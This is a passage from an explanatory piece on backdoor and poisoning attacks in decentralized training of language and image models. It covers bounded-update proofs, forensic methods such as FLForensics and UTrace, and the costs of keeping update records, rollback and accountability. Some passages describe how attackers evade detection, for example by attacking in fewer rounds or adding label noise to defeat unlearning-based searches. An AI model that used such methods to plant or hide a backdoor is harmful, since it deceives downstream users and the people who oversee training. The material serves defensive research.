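In tests on image classifiers, such a limit stopped a lone attacker from replacing the model in a single round. It also largely prevented an attacker who took part in every round from making the model misread common kinds of image. It worked much less well against attacks on rare inputs, such as planes in one airline's colours.

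The proofs add a lot of computation and upload traffic. For an update of 262,000 parameters, a fast machine needed 154 seconds to produce them, and the node had to upload 51 to 75 megabytes instead of about one. Checking only a random sample of the parameters cut the time to 9 seconds but hardly reduced the upload. Sampling also assumes that a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5% of its parameters.

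The largest model in the tests had 818,000 parameters. If the upload kept growing in proportion to model size, one update for a 72-billion-parameter model would be about 14 terabytes. An update for an adapter with ten million parameters would be about 2 gigabytes, which is more practical.

A hostile node can also disrupt secure aggregation by using the wrong masks, which makes the total meaningless. RoFL detects this but has to abandon the round. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a system that removes the disruptive nodes and finishes the sum. It needs three exchanges of messages per sum, compared with 9 to 13 for an earlier system with 1,000 participants, but each participant does about 1.6 times as much computing. The settings in its tests allow for at most 5% hostile participants, a limit that a single hostile node in a 16-node network would exceed.

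Neither system can show that an update is harmless. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) treats nodes that send correctly formed but harmful updates as a separate threat from those that try to read private updates or falsify the sum. Ma and colleagues guarantee only that attackers' updates can't go outside the permitted range. A backdoor within that range still reaches the model, and the server can't identify who sent it.

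### How large would a full record be?

When updates are public, an organiser can keep all of them. The size of such a record for Covenant-72B follows from its compression settings. For every block of 4,096 parameters, a node sends 64 values of 2 bits each, plus 12 bits per value to mark its position in the block:

64 × (12 + 2) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

For 72 billion parameters, this is about 2 gigabytes per update. Each update covers about 11.8 million tokens, so the run's 1.1 trillion tokens correspond to roughly 93,000 updates. Storing them all would take about 180 terabytes, which would fit on ten large hard drives.

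This estimate assumes that every update covered the standard amount of text, that the organiser kept only the updates included in the average, and that signatures and other extras take up negligible space. Keeping the rejected submissions too would raise the total to about 265 terabytes, but this may be worthwhile because they could include an attacker's early attempts.

Investigators could rebuild any later version of the model by starting from the original and applying the updates in order, if they also knew each round's step size. They wouldn't need a full copy of the model from each of the roughly 5,500 rounds, which would take about 790 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

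Repeating a node's work requires much more data, because the investigator also needs the node's internal state at the start of the round. For each parameter, that state includes two running averages and the change that compression left out. At four bytes each, these three numbers per parameter take up 864 gigabytes per update, or about 80,000 terabytes for the whole run.

Saving each node's state once every 100 rounds would reduce this to about 800 terabytes. But the investigator might then have to repeat 33 hours of a node's work to reach one suspicious update, using hardware that rounds numbers the same way as the node's.

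Storing the updates is therefore feasible. The harder part is deciding which of the 93,000 to examine.

### Working backwards from one bad answer

Researchers have developed several methods for narrowing the search for the source. Most start with a known example of the bad behaviour, such as an image that the model misclassified because of a backdoor.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, trace such a mistake to the training examples that caused it. They use unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen certain data:

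1. The investigator groups the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters.
2. He makes the model unlearn one group and checks whether it still makes the mistake.
3. If it does, he treats the group as innocent and removes it from the list of suspects.
4. He divides the remaining examples into new groups and repeats the process until he can't clear any more.

Testing whole groups matters because a backdoor usually depends on many examples, each with only a small effect. In one test, the loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09. It stayed low, at 0.02, after the model unlearned an innocent group, but rose to 6.91 after it unlearned a poisoned one.

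Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The searches took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics card. Shan and colleagues stress that false alarms must be rare because they could lead to false accusations.

However, the method works only if the investigator has all the training data and no more than half of it is poisoned. It also doesn't cover attackers who alter a model's parameters directly, as a hostile node can, because they may leave no poisoned examples to find.

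FLForensics looks for hostile participants instead of bad examples. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, give each participant a score for how much its updates helped to cause the mistake. With updates defined as in Covenant-72B, the score of node i is

sᵢ = Σ αₜ × gₜ · Δᵢ,ₜ

The sum runs over the rounds t for which the server saved the model and the updates. Here αₜ is the step size, gₜ is the gradient of the loss on the wrong answer, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A positive score means the node's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

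An honest participant can also get a high score. If a backdoor makes the model label cars as birds, an honest participant with many bird pictures also makes the answer "bird" more likely in general. The server therefore calculates a second score using random noise labelled as a bird. The honest participant tends to score high on both, while an attacker scores high only on the backdoored image. The server groups participants by their two scores and flags the groups that fit the attacker's pattern.

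In tests on four image datasets and one dataset of tweets, with 20% of the participants hostile, the method classified 95% to 100% of participants correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest participants and missed at most 12.5% of the attackers. Without the extra score, it wrongly flagged 10% to 16% of honest participants in 13 of the 15 tests. Shan and colleagues' method, adapted to the same setting, wrongly flagged 12.5% to 22.5% of honest participants on CIFAR-10.

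Attackers could hide by attacking less often. When they attacked in a random half of the training rounds, FLForensics missed 10% of the attackers and the backdoor worked 55% of the time. When they attacked in a fifth of the rounds, it missed 35% of them and the backdoor worked 20% of the time. That may be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger several times, although Jia and colleagues conclude that evading detection makes an attack ineffective.

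FLForensics would suit the Covenant-72B record well because it requires only the updates and the shared model, not the nodes' internal states. Scoring one bad answer over 5,500 rounds takes 5,500 gradients on a short text, and the extra score takes another 5,500. A single node processed 5,760 text sequences in one 20-minute round, so the calculation would be quick. Reading the record and rebuilding the models would probably take longer.

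It is less clear how accurate the result would be. The researchers tested FLForensics on classifiers with a fixed set of labels, and the score relies on each update changing the loss roughly in a straight line. The long local training and the size of a language model could make the score less reliable. An innocent node might score high because its assigned text happened to cover the same subject as the bad answer. FLForensics also can't work with secure aggregation.

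### Tracing data that must stay private

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) aims to find the owners of poisoned data without exposing anyone's data. Several servers jointly train a model on data that none of them can read. At certain points during training, the servers save compressed gradients for the training examples. When someone reports a mistake by the model, the servers compare its gradient with the saved ones and score each owner by that owner's most similar examples.

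UTrace scores each example separately, which avoids a weakness of unlearning. Suppose two owners hold the same poisoned examples. If the model unlearns only one owner's data, the other's copy keeps the backdoor working, so each owner looks innocent when tested alone. With UTrace, a copy held by another owner doesn't lower an example's score.

The main tests of UTrace used ten data owners and CIFAR-10 images, with the detection threshold set to flag very few honest owners. The table shows the share of malicious owners that UTrace identified.

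| Attack | One malicious owner | Four malicious owners |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images with a visible trigger | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Mislabelled images of one kind, without a trigger | 72% | 24% |
| Slightly altered, correctly labelled images, aimed at one target image | 50% | 0% |
| Slightly altered, correctly labelled images, aimed at a trigger | 35% | 0.2% |

Despite the low figures, the scores could help an investigator decide where to look first. In the third attack, the highest-ranked owner was always malicious, although the scores often weren't unusual enough to justify an accusation.

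Preparing the gradients for CIFAR-10 took 374 hours if all servers followed the rules, and 1,372 hours with protection against hostile servers. Each search then took less than four minutes on a fast local network. The servers also have to choose which points in training to save before anyone knows about an attack, so they may miss the period when the model learned the backdoor.

When an investigation starts from a reported mistake, Rose and colleagues note that someone could submit a false report to incriminate an innocent data owner. They designed their system on the assumption that nobody does this. Without that assumption, investigators would first have to confirm that the model produced the reported answer. Even then, the search would cover only the reported attack, so another backdoor in the same model could remain undiscovered.

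### Can the organisers undo the damage?

The most reliable repair is to return to a checkpoint from before the attack and train again without the attacker. Lidin and colleagues released intermediate checkpoints of Covenant-72B that could serve as starting points. But if an attacker had planted a backdoor halfway through training, the organisers would lose about 40 days of work by some 17 nodes. They would also need to know when the attack began, or they might restart from a checkpoint it had already affected.

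Damage is much easier to undo when it is detected early. RoFL's server can begin the next round while still checking the proofs from the last one. If a proof fails, the server resets the model and loses only one round. This works for an oversized update but not for a backdoor discovered after the model's release.

Subtracting the attacker's recorded update from the finished model works only if other nodes haven't built on that update. Suppose the update moves a parameter from its correct value of 0 to 8, and honest training then halves the error in every round. After three rounds, the parameter is at 1. Subtracting 8 would move it to −7, much further from the correct value. Subtraction might work better for parameters that honest nodes seldom change, where backdoors tend to last longest, but other layers may have adapted to the attacker's change.

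Jia and colleagues tested full retraining in a case where FLForensics had missed a tenth of the attackers. Retraining the image classifier without the flagged participants reduced the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6% and slightly raised normal accuracy, from 81.9% to 82.8%. They suggest that FedRecover, a method for rebuilding a clean model without retraining from scratch, could reduce the work required. The original attack was weak, so the test provides little evidence about whether retraining would remove a backdoor that almost always works.

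Unlearning avoids retraining but gives less certainty. Investigators must know which data to remove, and Rose and colleagues found that approximate unlearning can produce a model that differs greatly from one trained without those data. They exploited this by adding noise to the labels of backdoored images. A search based on unlearning then found only 22% of malicious owners in tests with one such owner and none in tests with four, while UTrace found at least 95% in both cases. Unlearning can also reduce a model's accuracy on normal inputs.

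Repairing a model doesn't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Covenant-72B's licence lets anyone use and modify the model, and the organisers can't force users to replace an old version with a repaired one.

### Who answers for the harm?

Kryś and colleagues warn that fully decentralized networks could train or run models with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". They worry mainly that nobody could shut down a dangerous model. The same lack of accountability would make it hard for victims of a backdoor to find anyone who could explain, repair or pay for the damage.

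Today's runs still have organisers, who can keep records, investigate complaints and warn users even if they can't identify the attacker. If they use a whitelist, they also have a named contributor to question.

A network can use a contributor's deposit to cover some of the damage without knowing who the contributor is, but only while it still holds the deposit. If it returns deposits at the end of a run and someone finds a backdoor a year later, it has nothing to take. Holding every deposit for another year would discourage honest contributors, and the network would still need convincing evidence before it could take one.

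If a training run has no organiser, the company that offers the model to the public may be the only party that victims can find. It could test the model before release and withdraw it after a complaint, but it could trace a backdoor to a node only if someone had kept the updates each node sent.
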